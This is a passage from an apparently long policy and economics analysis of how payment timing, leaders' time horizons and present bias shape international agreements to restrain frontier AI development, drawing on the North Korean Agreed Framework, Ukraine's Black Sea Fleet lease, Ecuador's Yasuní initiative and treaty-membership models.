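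This is an extreme case, because closing a programme usually does some damage. Researchers take other jobs and hardware ages. The more a restart would cost, the less money the buyer needs to hold back. If the leader shipped his chips abroad and couldn't replace them, the buyer could safely pay most of the money upfront. A promise to stop training new models is much easier to reverse, so the buyer should pay later.

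Economists have studied this problem mainly in employment and lending. *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Ray, 2002) analyses relationships in which one party must honour the current agreement but the other can break it. In one example, an employer pays a worker who could take the wage and shirk. Promising the worker more next year gives him a reason to work hard this year, so the best arrangements postpone his rewards. In one version, the worker at first gains nothing from the job, even as his hours rise, but later he receives all the surplus from it. The exception is a worker with all the bargaining power, who gets the good terms from the start.

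In the AI bargain, the state that has closed its programme is in the worker's position, so this argument favours paying it late. But Ray assumes that both sides are equally patient, which removes the reason for paying early. Krasikov, Lamba and Mettral (2020) study a payer who is more patient than the recipient. The payer wants to delay rewards to strengthen incentives, but has to pay the recipient extra for waiting. *Impatience vs. incentives* (Zhu and Opp, 2014) finds that when these two forces conflict strongly, the best contract alternates between favouring one party and favouring the other.

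A real agreement could approximate this by paying a bonus on signing and another each time the leader renewed the commitment. It could also start small. Martimort, Semenov and Stole (2015) consider a seller who might trade at high prices early on and then break the contract, which they call a "take-the-money-and-run" strategy. They find that the buyer can prevent it by delaying payment and letting the volume of trade grow. For AI, the equivalent might be a one-year pause on the largest training runs for a modest sum, followed by longer commitments and larger payments.

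Some laboratory evidence suggests that people settle on paying the less patient side early without using any theory. In *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, Agranov, Kim and Yariv had people play repeated coordination games in which some players discounted the future more than others. The more impatient players tended to get their higher payoffs first, and even a small difference in discounting significantly reduced coordination failures. But the players couldn't lose office or secretly build anything, so the experiment is better evidence of how people divide gains than of how they prevent cheating.

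### A payer who will also be gone

So far the buyer has been a patient state, but a leader makes its decisions too. Suppose the buyer's president must leave office in exactly four years, has ordinary impatience of 3% and doesn't care what happens afterwards. The lump sum costs her 94. The yearly payments cost her 106, because she counts only the first four, and the 1,550 in year ten costs her nothing.

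For her country, the lump sum would be by far the cheapest of the three options, at 94 against 1,150 for the deferred payment. She would still choose the deferred payment, and would hardly care whether it was 1,550 or 3,000. The same incentive may lead governments to run deficits when they are likely to lose the next election, but a promise to a foreign government may not appear in the budget for years.

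The president would still find it hard to satisfy the insecure leader with distant promises, but could more easily agree on deferred payment with a secure one. The secure leader in the example, whose effective discount rate is 8%, wants either 518 on signing or about 1,153 in year ten. She is willing to wait, and the president is keen to pay later. The deferred payment costs the president's country 854 in today's terms, about two thirds more than paying on signing, but neither negotiator would have a reason to object.

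The president may hesitate to promise payments that her successors would have to make if she cares about her party or her reputation, and a legislature may refuse to approve the promise. The other side may also doubt that her successors will pay, since President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal that President Obama had made. It may then ask for still more to cover the risk.

### Which benefits arrive in time to matter

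Negotiators could offer much more than money. The table lists benefits that an AI restraint package might contain, sorted by a rough judgement of how soon each would arrive.

| Benefit | When it arrives | Credit for the leader who signs | What the payer can withhold after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | On signing or soon after | High, and the leader can choose who gets it | Only what it has not yet paid |
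| Security guarantee | Announced on signing, but tested only in a crisis | High at the signing ceremony | All of it, at some cost to the payer's reputation |
| Access to advanced models | Weeks or months | High if hospitals and schools use them | All future access |
| Remote computing access | Weeks or months | Moderate, since few voters see it | All future access |
| Chips | Months, or years if data centres and power plants must come first | High when a new facility opens | Only later deliveries |
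| Share of later AI profits | Years | Low, since successors collect the money | All later payments |

Remote computing and access to models seem to fit the conflicting demands best. Both can start while the leader is still new in office, and both give the recipient a reason to keep complying, because the payer can switch them off. They may also cost the payer much less than they are worth to the recipient, if the payer's companies have already built the models. But a leader gets little credit for something that people can already buy.

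Payment in physical chips is riskier than remote access because a country that has the chips may be able to cheat by using them to restart its programme. But a leader who wants something to show for the deal may prefer a building named after him to remote access.

A security guarantee works particularly well between two leaders with short horizons. The recipient can announce it immediately, and if a crisis ever comes, most of the burden will fall on the successors of the leader who gave it. It is less useful to a ruler who fears his own generals more than a foreign army.

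A share of AI profits is nearly worthless to the insecure leader unless he can borrow against it. If investors would lend to his government at 3%, a promise of 127 in ten years would raise 94 today, so he would get money early without the payer having to pay early. But the debt would fall on his successors. The payer could also cancel the profits if the country restarted its programme, so investors would either charge more or insist on a promise that the payer couldn't cancel, which would remove the country's incentive to comply.

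### Oil first, reactors later

The closest precedent for paying a state to stop a dangerous programme is the Agreed Framework, which the United States and North Korea signed on October 21, 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme at once and eventually dismantle it. In return it would get two light-water reactors, which are harder to use for making weapons, and fuel oil until the first reactor was finished.

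The benefits were due at very different times. The *Agreed Framework* called for oil deliveries to begin within three months and rise to 500,000 tons a year, and it set a target date of 2003 for the reactors. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Ambassador Robert Gallucci* (1994), the American negotiator valued the reactors at about $4 billion and said North Korea would receive no significant nuclear components until it had satisfied international inspectors about its past activities, probably in about five years. Holding back the most valuable part gave North Korea a reason to cooperate.

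Most of the value in the Clinton administration's nuclear deal with North Korea was due late, although the Heritage Foundation's *The Clinton Nuclear Deal with Pyongyang* criticised the agreement as "front loaded" in North Korea's favour. A ruler who faced the average autocrat's risk of losing office, and who cared nothing about his successors, would have valued $4 billion of reactors nine years away at about $720 million. North Korea was also supposed to repay the cost of the reactors over twenty years, according to the Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Nuclear Development Halts "Inter-Korean Light Water Reactor" Project*.

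Deferral also meant that the leader who approved the agreement would have to deliver little of it himself. In *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances*, Clinton (1994) promised Kim Jong Il that he would use "the full powers of my office" to arrange the reactors. He also promised to provide them from the United States, subject to congressional approval, if the project fell through for reasons beyond North Korea's control. Even if he won a second term, he would have to leave office by January 2001, two years before the reactors were due.

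Other countries would pay for most of the reactors. By 2000, the estimated cost had reached $4.6 billion, of which South Korea had pledged $3.22 billion and Japan $1 billion (The Japan Times, *Japan signs pact for North Korea reactors*, 2000). American money covered only the oil and the running costs of the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), the international consortium running the project. *Foreign Assistance to North Korea* (Manyin and Nikitin, 2010) puts the American total at $403.7 million, with annual spending rising from $9.5 million in 1995 to $90.5 million in 2002.

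Senior Clinton administration officials also said privately at the time that they didn't expect Kim's government to last until the reactors were due, according to a New York Times report quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Hillary's Carrots* (2006). Most members of a panel that the CIA convened in 1997 doubted that North Korea could go on as it was for more than five years, according to Wampler's *North Korea's Collapse* (2006).

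If a regime has an even chance of lasting five years and faces the same risk every year, it has only a 29% chance of lasting nine. Anyone who believed those odds in 1994 would have expected to pay for less than a third of the reactors. The recipient's survival therefore also affects the payer's calculation, because a promise to a government about to collapse costs very little. But officials didn't all agree, and Wampler also cites an April 1996 briefing for Clinton that concluded the regime's survival was not under serious threat in the near term.

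Both the oil deliveries and the reactors fell behind schedule. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 105-652*, KEDO was $47 million in debt and late with its oil. North Korea accused the United States of breaking its commitments and began maintenance work on its sealed plutonium separation plant. The oil was a small part of the package, but North Korea reacted to the late deliveries long before the reactors were due. Japan froze its financial support in August 1998 after North Korea fired a missile over its territory, and by 2002 the reactors looked unlikely to be ready until well after 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002).

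The agreement broke down that autumn, under a new American president, after reports that North Korea had a secret uranium enrichment programme. KEDO's board stopped the oil deliveries from December 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors the same month, announced in January that it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and restarted its frozen facilities. KEDO ended the reactor project in May 2006, when it was 34.5% complete, according to NTI's *Geumho Jigu Light Water Reactor Site*. South Korea had spent more than $1.1 billion on it.

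The plutonium freeze lasted eight years, while the oil was arriving and the reactors were still to come, and ended within weeks of the oil stopping. That fits the idea that ongoing payments buy ongoing compliance, although the enrichment allegations suggest that the regime was also preparing an alternative. The case shows much less about Kim's time horizon. Gallucci thought the threat of United Nations sanctions was growing when North Korea returned to the talks, and nobody knows whether Kim would have taken less money sooner. Kim was the son of the previous ruler and had a family to succeed him, so he may have cared a great deal about reactors that would arrive after his death.

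A later agreement, made in 2007, promised North Korea aid in smaller instalments. The country would receive 50,000 tons of oil for shutting down its main nuclear site and up to a million tons in all, with most of the oil arriving as it disabled facilities and declared its nuclear programmes. Manyin and Nikitin report that other countries had delivered the equivalent of about 745,000 tons by the time the talks collapsed in 2009. Delivering the oil in steps limited how much the donors could lose at any point, but it didn't get North Korea to take the final step of giving up its weapons.

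### Cheap gas for a naval base

In April 2010, two months after taking office, Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, agreed to let Russia keep its Black Sea Fleet in Crimea for another 25 years. The deal extended Russia's lease from 2017 to 2042, as the Los Angeles Times' *Ukraine extends lease for Russian naval fleet* (2010) reported. In exchange, Russia cut the price of its gas by 30%, with the discount capped at $100 per thousand cubic metres.

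Yanukovych said the discount would save Ukraine $40 billion over ten years, according to Deutsche Welle's *Eastern rapprochement* (2010). Diploweb's *Russia's Black Sea fleet in Sevastopol beyond 2017* put the savings at about $2.8 billion in 2010 and $4 billion in each of the following ten years. The savings began in 2010, but nothing changed at the naval base for the first seven years.

Part of the discount was also an advance on later income. Russia would keep paying its existing rent of $98 million a year until 2017. Yanukovych put the rent after that at $1.2 billion a year, but Ukraine would deduct its gas savings from it, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Ukraine deals anything but simple*. Over twenty-five years, that rent comes to $30 billion, less than the discount Yanukovych advertised. If those figures were right, later governments might have hosted the fleet for decades without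 collecting any cash rent.

The discounting formula shows how attractive the agreement could be to a leader who didn't expect to stay in office. Suppose the discount is worth $4 billion a year for ten years, and hosting the fleet from 2017 to 2042 costs Ukraine the same amount every year in lost security and independence. At a discount rate of 3%, the agreement is worth signing if that cost is below about $2.4 billion a year. For a leader who discounts at 28% and cares nothing about his successors, it is worth signing at any cost below about $27 billion a year.

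The lower price didn't last. Russia had tied the discount to a gas price that could change, and according to the Encyclopedia of Ukraine, the price Ukraine paid rose from $234 in June 2010 to $430 in January 2013. Household gas prices also rose 50% in mid-2010, as the International Monetary Fund required for a $15 billion loan, so Yanukovych may have got little credit from consumers. He fled the country in February 2014. Russia annexed Crimea the following month and then renounced the agreement, three years before the extended lease would have begun.

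Of the three cases, this one most clearly shows the timing the theory predicts, because an elected leader took benefits during his own term and left the costs for later. But Yanukovych had other reasons to sign, and a patient president in the same position might have signed too. The financial crisis had hit Ukraine very hard, and a country that can't borrow cheaply needs money early however long its leader expects to last. Yanukovych was also friendly to Russia, so he may have thought the fleet did Ukraine little harm.

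The case suggests that payments for AI restraint are risky for the recipient when their value depends on a price the payer can influence. A promise of computing access at 30% below the market rate would be worth much less if the market rate doubled. A leader with a short horizon might not mind if the increase came after the next election.

### The money that never came

In 2007 Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, offered to leave 846 million barrels of oil under Yasuní National Park in the Amazon. The oil, in the Ishpingo, Tambococha and Tiputini (ITT) fields, was about a fifth of the country's reserves. In return he asked the rest of the world for at least $3.6 billion, which the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Ecuador Yasuní ITT Initiative* describes as half the revenue Ecuador would give up. Leaving the oil in the ground would avoid an estimated 400 million tons of carbon dioxide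 emissions, so Correa was asking for about $9 a ton.

According to Amazon Watch, Correa asked donors to pay over 13 years rather than upfront, which works out at about $277 million a year. The United Nations Development Programme and Ecuador set up a trust fund in August 2010 to receive the money. Michigan Public (2013) reported that the fund held only $6.5 million at the end of 2012.

Correa cancelled the initiative on August 15, 2013, and asked the National Assembly to allow drilling. *Ecuador dumps Amazon nature for oil scheme* (2013) reports that Ecuador had received $13.3 million, or 0.37% of its target. Donors had pledged another $116 million, according to Americas Quarterly, but the two sums together were less than 4% of the target. Correa said that protecting the whole park would leave "no resources to meet the urgent needs of our people". Ten years later, Ecuadorians voted in a referendum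 to stop drilling in the ITT fields, without the international payment Correa had asked for.

Correa's offer failed because the buyers didn't pay. The climate benefits would go to the whole world over many decades, so each government could leave the cost to others, and its own leader would get little from contributing. Donors may also have worried that a later president would drill after they had paid. Impatience seems a poor explanation for Correa's decision, since he had waited six years, had just won another four-year term, and had wanted a payment schedule that would outlast his presidency.

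The case can't show whether a large early payment would have kept the oil in the ground, because nobody made one. It does show a problem with asking a leader to accept the losses from restraint while the compensation is still being raised. Ecuador went without the oil revenue from the start, and every year without donations made drilling look better. The same could happen to a country that paused its frontier AI programme in exchange for contributions to an international fund. A single rich payer, or a fund that held the money before the pause began, would avoid at least that problem.

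### When a new leader takes over a weapons programme

Three cases can't show how often inducements work. In *Delaying Doomsday*, Mehta (2020) studied every state that had engaged in nuclear weapons activity. She recorded the political, military and economic rewards that others offered them, along with economic and military punishments. Her results supported the theory that these inducements make states more likely to give up their programmes. She argues that inducements from the United States can persuade even very committed states to stop.

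She also found evidence that changes of leadership play a role. A new leader might be easier to persuade because he may have no personal attachment to a programme his predecessor started, and he can abandon it without admitting a mistake. New leaders, especially autocrats, are also less secure than established ones, so they may value quick rewards more highly.

Only the last of these reasons concerns the survival horizon. A new leader brings a different risk of losing office, a different view of what the weapons are worth, and perhaps different supporters. Because these change together, Mehta's result can't show which one matters.

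It is also hard to judge inducements by their record, because the United States doesn't make offers at random. It may be more generous to governments it already expects to accept, which would make rewards look more effective than they are. It could equally save its largest offers for the most stubborn governments, which would make rewards look less effective than they are.

If the finding carries over to frontier AI, the months after a change of leader would be a good time to make an offer, provided it delivered something early. But an inherited AI programme may be more useful to a new leader than an unfinished bomb, which does little for a government until it works. A frontier AI programme may already be earning money and supplying models to the army. A leader who gives it up would lose those benefits in his first year, when the loss would hurt him most.

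## Which packages does a present-biased government accept?

A leader who discounts at a steady 28% a year is impatient but consistent, so if he turns down a trade today, he would also turn down the same trade starting in five years. A present-biased government gives the present extra weight over all later dates, so it may agree to AI restraint that starts in five years and then refuse to begin when the time comes.

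### A plan that looks good until it starts

β-δ discounting is the simplest way to represent this. The formula multiplies a payoff t years away by δ to the power t, as ordinary discounting does, and then multiplies every future payoff by β, a number below 1. Harstad (2015), in *Investment Policy for Time-Inconsistent Discounters*, traces it to a 1968 paper by Phelps and Pollak about how much one generation cares about later ones. He also cites an estimate by Laibson and colleagues that people discount at about 15% a year in the short term but only 3.8% in the long term.

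Suppose a government has a β of 0.6 and a δ of 0.95. A year of AI restraint would cost it 10 in lost income and trouble with its AI companies, and would bring 14 in payments and added safety a year later. If the restraint starts now, the government values the trade at

−10 + 0.6 × 0.95 × 14 = −2.0

and refuses. If the same trade starts in five years, the value is

0.6 × (−10 × 0.95^5 + 14 × 0.95^6) = +1.5

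and the government accepts. Five years later the cost is in the present, the value is back to −2.0, and the government wants to get out.

An impatient government with no present bias could also refuse the immediate trade. If it multiplied payoffs by 0.57 (0.6 × 0.95) for every year of delay, it would value that trade at −2.0, as the present-biased government does, but it would value the delayed trade at −0.1 and refuse that too. So if an offer of immediate restraint fails, proposing the same terms with a later start could help a negotiator tell whether the refusal came from present bias or general impatience.

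The present-biased government would most like a package with benefits now and restraint later. To start restraint immediately, it would want an extra 2.0 on signing. To start in five years, it needs no extra payment and would give up as much as 1.5 to secure the agreement. It would also accept a signing bonus, but the buyer would do better to save the money for year five, when the government will want another 2.0 to go ahead. For a buyer with the same δ and no present bias, promising that 2.0 costs about 1.6 in today's terms. A penalty could also keep the government in the agreement, but if it arrived a year after the breach, it would have to be at least 3.5, because the government counts each unit of it as only 0.57.

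Whether the government foresees this problem also matters. A naive government expects to carry out its plan, so it has no reason to ask for penalties. A sophisticated one knows it will be tempted to back out, and may want an agreement that penalizes it for doing so.

### How turnover produces present bias

Politicians may be present-biased simply because people are. But turnover can produce the same behaviour in leaders who are perfectly consistent as individuals. Take a leader with ordinary impatience ρ, a constant hazard h and an after-office weight θ. For a payoff T years away, the rate at which this leader marks it down for arriving slightly later is

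ρ + h × (1 − θ)S / [θ + (1 − θ)S]

where S is the chance of still being in power after T years. S is 1 at the start, so the rate begins at ρ + h(1 − θ). As S shrinks towards zero, the rate falls towards ρ. With ρ at 3% and h at 25%, the rates are:

| Years ahead | θ = 0 | θ = 0.3 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 20.5% | 3% |
| 5 | 28% | 13.0% | 3% |
| 10 | 28% | 7.0% | 3% |
| 20 | 28% | 3.4% | 3% |

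The leader with a θ of 0.3 dislikes delay now because he might lose office before the payoff arrives, and it would then be worth less to him. He will almost certainly be out of office by year 20, so he hardly minds whether a payoff arrives in year 20 or year 21.

This leader would refuse to give up 10 now for 14 in three years, because that trade is worth −1.9 to him. He would accept the same trade if it started in ten years, because the delayed version is worth +0.5 to him. But if the leader in office ten years from now has the same hazard and θ, that leader will refuse to begin, so the plan fails even if no individual is weak-willed.

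If the chance of losing office is constant over time, this kind of present bias requires θ, the weight a leader gives to what happens after he leaves, to be between 0 and 1. A leader who gives it no weight would refuse the trade at any date, and one who gives it full weight would accept it at any date. Only a leader in between would promise restraint that he would not begin himself. A fixed term limit changes the pattern, because a president who is sure to serve until a known date has a particular reason to put the costs just after it.

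The idea that turnover distorts leaders' choices over time comes from political economists studying government debt. In a 1990 model by Alesina and Tabellini, parties disagree about what the government should spend money on, so each wants the spending to happen while it governs. Amador later showed that turnover can give incumbents the preferences of a present-biased person. *Growth in the Shadow of Expropriation* (Aguiar and Amador, 2011) applies this to economic growth, using a model in which a party gets more out of public spending when it is in power. The governing party behaves exactly as the β-δ formula predicts if incumbents have no advantage in keeping office. If they have one, the bias fades gradually, as in the middle column of the table.

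How biased a government will be depends on how long a party that loses office expects to stay out, as well as on how often governments change. Aguiar and Amador cite evidence that Asian and Latin American countries changed governments about equally often, but that Latin America had many more coups and other major changes. A party that expects to return after the next election loses less by leaving office than one that expects a coup to end its career. In their model, a better chance of keeping office can worsen the distortion if losing office means staying out for a long time.

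In their model, present bias and steady impatience also have different long-run effects. If citizens discount at the world interest rate, an economy with present-biased governments still reaches the efficient level of investment, but more slowly, because every government is willing to support good policy in the distant future. This suggests that a government's enthusiasm for an AI pause in fifteen years is weak evidence that it would accept one next year.

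Harstad (2024), in *The Politics of Global Public Goods*, gives a simple formula for the size of the bias. A dollar of public money is worth 1 to a party out of office and 1 + Δ to the party in office, which can spend it on its favourite projects. If the party in power now has a probability p of governing in any future period, then

β = (1 + pΔ)/(1 + Δ)

If Δ is 1 and p is 20%, β is 0.6, as in the worked example. If p is 100%, β is 1 and the bias disappears.

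Disagreement within a government can also produce present bias. Harstad notes that collective decisions become inconsistent over time when members have different discount rates, even if each member is consistent. Suppose a cabinet gives equal weight to a minister who discounts at 28% and an official who discounts at 3%. Its joint rate starts at 15.5% and falls towards 3% as payoffs get more distant, because the minister gives distant payoffs so little weight that the official's view decides. The arithmetic is the same as for a leader with a θ of 0.5.

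Voters are a less certain source of present bias, since *Why do citizens discount the future?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2012) found that voters' bias towards the present came largely from doubt that future benefits would arrive, not from impatience. Still, if voters thought that every future benefit had a 40% chance of never arriving, however long the delay, they would multiply its value by 0.6, as a government with a β of 0.6 does.

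### Signing a treaty to bind the next government

A government that wants its successors to show restraint but can't make them might sign a treaty for that purpose. *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties* (Harstad and Kessler 2024; published in the Journal of Public Economics in 2025) models this idea for environmental agreements.

In their model, each country chooses how much to pollute. A unit of pollution does harm γ (gamma) in the country that emits it and harm ε (epsilon) in every other country. Cutting pollution costs money now, and the harm it avoids comes later. They define the bias as

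β = [b − (1 − p)Δ]/b

Here b measures how costly it is for the party in power to cut emissions, p is the probability that this party will be in power at a given future date, and Δ is the extra value of a dollar to the party in power. A cut made today costs today's party b. With probability 1 − p, somebody else will govern when a future cut falls due, and the money spent on it would then lack the extra value Δ for today's party. So a future cut costs today's party only b − (1 − p)Δ, and β is the ratio of the two costs. (Setting b to 1 + Δ gives the formula in Harstad's chapter.)

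If β is 0.5, today's government wants future governments to cut emissions twice as much as they would choose to. A treaty can make them do it, which gives today's government a reason to join apart from what other countries offer in return.

In the standard theory, without present bias, no more than three countries join. Members agree to cut by the amount that is best for the whole group, so each new member obliges the others to cut a little more. If m countries join, each gains from the extra cuts of the m − 1 others. But the extra amount it must cut itself also grows with m − 1, and the cost of that extra amount grows with the square of m − 1. From the fourth member on, the cost exceeds the gain. Economists consider this a paradox, since many environmental treaties have far more than three members.

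With present bias, Harstad and Kessler give the limit as

m ≤ 2 + √[1 + (1 − β²)/(ε/γ)²]

Suppose pollution does a quarter as much harm in each foreign country as at home, so ε/γ is 0.25, and β is 0.5. The number under the root is 13, so m can be at most 5.6, and five countries join instead of three.

The formula contains an algebra mistake, though. In the last step of the proof, the expression β² − 2β becomes −β², and the two are equal only if β is 0 or 1. Without the mistake, the formula has (1 − β)² in place of 1 − β², and the limit in this example is 4.2, so only four countries join. In the corrected version, a country wants to be a member if

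(1 − β)² + 2(m − 1)(ε/γ)² ≥ (m − 1)²(ε/γ)²

The term (1 − β)² is the government's gain from binding its successors, 2(m − 1)(ε/γ)² is its gain from the other members' extra cuts, and the right-hand side is its loss from cutting more than it wants even its successors to cut. The gains exceed the loss with four members (0.63 against 0.56) but not with five (0.75 against 1).

| Harm in each other country, relative to harm at home (ε/γ) | Members without bias | Members if β = 0.5, published formula | Members if β = 0.5, corrected |
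|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The correction makes the effect smaller but doesn't reverse it. When harm affects other countries as much as the country that causes it, the limit is three members under either formula, however strong the bias. A full agreement would then require cuts so large that the benefit of binding a successor can't make up for them.

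### When the bias is too strong

Countries also have to carry out the agreement. Harstad and Kessler suppose if one member breaks its promise, the others give up on the treaty with probability q. A moderately biased government has more to lose from a collapse, because it expects its successors would then go back to doing too little. A strongly biased one breaks the treaty anyway, because doing so saves money today and any punishment comes later.

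They illustrate this with a δ of 0.9 and an even chance that the others give up. If ε/γ is also 0.25 and there are four members, their compliance condition holds when β is between about 0.22 and 0.89. Four countries will join only if β is below about 0.57. So governments with a β of 0.5 would sign a four-member agreement and keep it, but governments with a β of 0.2 would sign it and then break it.

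Delay also affects who joins. In the model, obligations begin in the period after signing, so the government that signs gives up nothing. Harstad and Kessler point out that an agreement with immediate effect would attract fewer members. The AI Futures Project's plan also includes a delay, with signing in 2029 and a pause in 2035, though possibly for a different reason.

Governments have less use for such a treaty if they can bind their successors at home. If a constitution or an independent agency could bind them reliably, the limit would go back to three members. But a new government that breaks a domestic commitment can usually announce another and avoid punishment. This is harder under a treaty because foreign partners would have to agree to it.

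Harstad and Kessler also consider a simpler convention, which requires the same effort from each member however many others join. Without present bias, no government would sign, because joining doesn't make anyone else do more. With present bias, a government would sign if the required proportional increase in its efforts were no more than 2(1 − β)/β. If β is 0.5, it would agree to triple its successors' efforts, although it would prefer to double them.

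They use this to explain the Ramsar Convention on Wetlands, which came into force in 1975 with 23 members and now has 172. Each new member must protect at least one wetland on its own territory, and existing members don't have to do anything more. An AI convention could similarly require every member to license large training runs or let inspectors into its data centres. But each government would like to exempt itself while keeping its successors bound, so the convention would probably need a long notice period for withdrawal.

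The theory fits the fact that democracies generally sign more environmental treaties than autocracies do. But many other differences between the two could explain this, and autocracies sign investment treaties more readily. In both cases, governments may be using foreign partners to make promises that nobody would otherwise believe or keep.

### Which AI harms stay at home

To apply the model to AI, a negotiator would need to know how much of the harm from frontier AI falls on the country that develops it. No one has measured γ or ε for AI, so the following is a rough judgement.

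At one extreme, AI that escaped human control, or a pandemic engineered with help from an AI model, could harm every country about equally. For these dangers ε is close to γ, as it is for greenhouse gases, and present bias does not increase the number of countries that would join a full agreement.

Other harms are more local. Data centres raise electricity demand where they are built, and a government that automates its police mainly threatens its own citizens. A leader might want to stop a successor from automating the police, particularly if the successor could use them against him. Cyberattacks are in between, since criminals can use a model against targets anywhere but may find some countries' banks and hospitals easier to reach.

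Job losses depend more on where companies use AI than on where it is developed, so a country that closed its frontier programme could still lose jobs if its companies bought foreign models. If the treaty covers development, ε may therefore be close to γ even for unemployment, which seems like a local harm. The ratio ε/γ would be much lower for a treaty on how governments and companies use AI at home.

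This is discouraging for AI restraint, because present bias helps least with the dangers that most need an international agreement. A treaty might get around this by combining local and global rules, so that a government can bind its successors on surveillance or electricity in return for accepting limits on training. The model doesn't cover such combinations, and the additional rules could give more people a reason to oppose the treaty.

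A limit of three members may matter less for AI than for the climate. If nearly all frontier development happened in the United States and China, an agreement between them would cover most of the danger, and neither country would need present bias as a reason to join. The extra members would matter more once other countries could build the same systems. The model also assumes that all countries have the same costs and benefits, which fits AI poorly.

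### Agreements made to be broken by the other side

In Harstad and Kessler's model, signing a treaty doesn't affect who wins the next election. *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016) studies the case where it does. The paper begins by asking why governments negotiate so many environmental treaties with no effective means of enforcement. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol on climate change but never ratified it, and Canada ratified it and later withdrew.

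Their model has a green party, which finds it relatively cheap to comply with a treaty, and a brown party, which finds it expensive. The party in power negotiates with a foreign country over the penalty for breaking the treaty. The winner of the next election then decides whether to comply.

Suppose the green party puts the cost of compliance at 6, the brown party puts it at 14, and the median voter, whose vote decides the election, puts it at 10. Both parties would comply if the penalty were above 14, and neither would if it were below 6. In both cases the treaty gives the voter no reason to prefer one party over the other, so signing it doesn't help the incumbent.

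With a penalty between 6 and 14, only the green party would comply, and the treaty becomes an election issue. A green incumbent would choose a penalty near the top of the range, such as 13. The brown party would break the treaty and the country would pay 13. The voter would rather comply for 10, and so has a reason to keep the green party in power. A brown incumbent would choose a penalty near the bottom, such as 7. The voter would then rather pay the penalty than comply, which favours the brown party.

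If holding office is valuable enough, both kinds of incumbent always sign a treaty of this weak type, even when the country would be better off with a strong treaty or none. The treaties are also more ambitious than they would be without elections, because an incumbent who knows the treaty may not last promises more to compensate. Raising a penalty that is set from outside may not help. When the treaty also covers investment in clean technology, incumbents respond to a higher penalty by investing less, which leaves compliance just as uncertain.

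A president who favoured AI restraint might sign an ambitious agreement with penalties just low enough that a rival more enthusiastic about AI would refuse to comply. She could then campaign as the only candidate who would keep the country in it. A president who opposed restraint could instead promise to take the country out at a low penalty. Harstad and Kessler mention a related model by Spycher in which an incumbent tries to make voters wary of the opposition by negotiating an unpopular treaty that only the opposition would ratify.

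The two theories predict that the same short-lived government will accept different agreements. A leader who mainly wants to control what her successors do should want heavy penalties, while one who mainly wants to win the next election should want penalties that her opponent would accept rather than comply. In Battaglini and Harstad's model, incumbents who put no value on staying in office, or whose chances don't depend on the treaty, sign either a strong treaty or none. So a president who can't run again may be a better partner for a strict AI agreement than one seeking re-election, unless she wants to help her party's next candidate.

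The evidence for this explanation is limited. Battaglini and Harstad describe their own evidence as preliminary. Weak treaties also have simpler explanations, such as countries being unwilling to punish one another. Battaglini and Harstad also note that trade and arms control agreements tend to have better enforcement than environmental ones. An AI restraint agreement would probably be more like an arms control agreement, because each side would fear that the other was cheating.

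### What a secure leader wants to keep

Governments that expect to stay in power may be less willing to accept limits on their future policies. *Thinking Ahead* (Blake 2013), a study of international investment agreements, argues that governments with long time horizons value future policy freedom more because they expect to use it themselves. A government that expects to lose power soon would be giving up its successors' freedom, which it values much less.

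This goes against the common view that far-sighted governments make better treaty partners. It also gives a secure leader another reason to ask for more in return for restraint. She expects to still be in office if AGI turns out to be safer or more valuable than she thought, so she might accept a pause but insist on a review every two years or a right to withdraw. An insecure leader might sign a permanent ban without much argument.

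Blake's argument and Harstad and Kessler's both imply that leaders who expect to leave office are more willing to bind their successors. In Battaglini and Harstad's argument, by contrast, an incumbent deliberately leaves the decision open. Giving up frontier AI would restrict a government much more than an investment agreement does, so every kind of leader could value freedom more.

### How restraint looks from far away

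People may also change their minds about a plan because they think about it differently as it gets closer. Krebs and Rapport (2012), in *International Relations and the Psychology of Time Horizons*, applied a psychological theory of this shift to international politics. According to the theory, people think about distant events abstractly and focus on whether the goal is desirable, but as an event nears they think about the details and whether it is feasible.

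In 2029, a cabinet might therefore see a pause in 2035 as a way to keep humanity safe. By 2034 the same cabinet would be discussing which data centres to shut, what to do with the staff and how inspectors would get into military sites. The result looks like present bias, but it arises because the cabinet hadn't thought much about these difficulties in 2029, not because it knowingly gave them less weight.

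The remedy is different too. A government that gives too little weight to future costs needs a penalty or a later payment to keep it in the agreement. One that has overlooked the costs might benefit from working through them before it signs, with a list of facilities and a budget for each year. That could make the agreement last longer, but it could also deter the government from signing, so a negotiator who only wants a signature has good reason to keep the discussion abstract.

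### Terms that would appeal, and what is wrong with them

Bergmann and Moretti (2026), in *Trading budget deficits for public investment*, study how strict budget rules should be for present-biased governments. They find that if the bias is moderate, a ban on deficits is worse than no rule because it prevents useful investment, and a rule that allows a sensible amount of borrowing works better. If the bias is substantial, the ban works best of the three. By analogy, a moderately biased government might do better with a cap on the largest training runs than with a complete ban, although the comparison leaves out catastrophes, which could justify a ban whatever the bias.

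A package could also include technology that makes later restraint easier. Harstad (2020), in *Technology and Time Inconsistency*, argues that politicians who fear losing power can influence their successors through technology, for instance by investing in clean energy so that later governments can cut emissions more easily. In an earlier version of the argument, Harstad adds that they should tax technologies that complement pollution. He also argues there that basic research deserves the largest subsidies if discount rates keep falling the further ahead a leader looks, as they do for the leader with a θ of 0.3.

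For AI, this might mean paying now for better ways to verify what chips are doing, or for specialised medical systems that would give hospitals much of what they want without frontier models. A present-biased leader could like this because the money is spent at home during his term. But the same research could help a later government restart its frontier programme.

| Term | Why a present-biased government would like it | Main weakness |
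|---|---|---|
| Restraint begins several years after signing | A later government bears the cost | The later government will want to cancel, and AGI may arrive first |
| Cash or computing access on signing | It gets full weight, with no β | The payer has less left to withhold when restraint begins |
| A second payment when restraint begins | It costs the government nothing now and makes the plan more believable | It has little appeal at signing, and the payer may not deliver |
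| The same fixed obligations for every member | It can bind its successors without waiting for other countries | The obligations may be too small to deal with global dangers |
| A modest penalty for leaving | The incumbent can make the agreement an election issue | The other party may win and leave |
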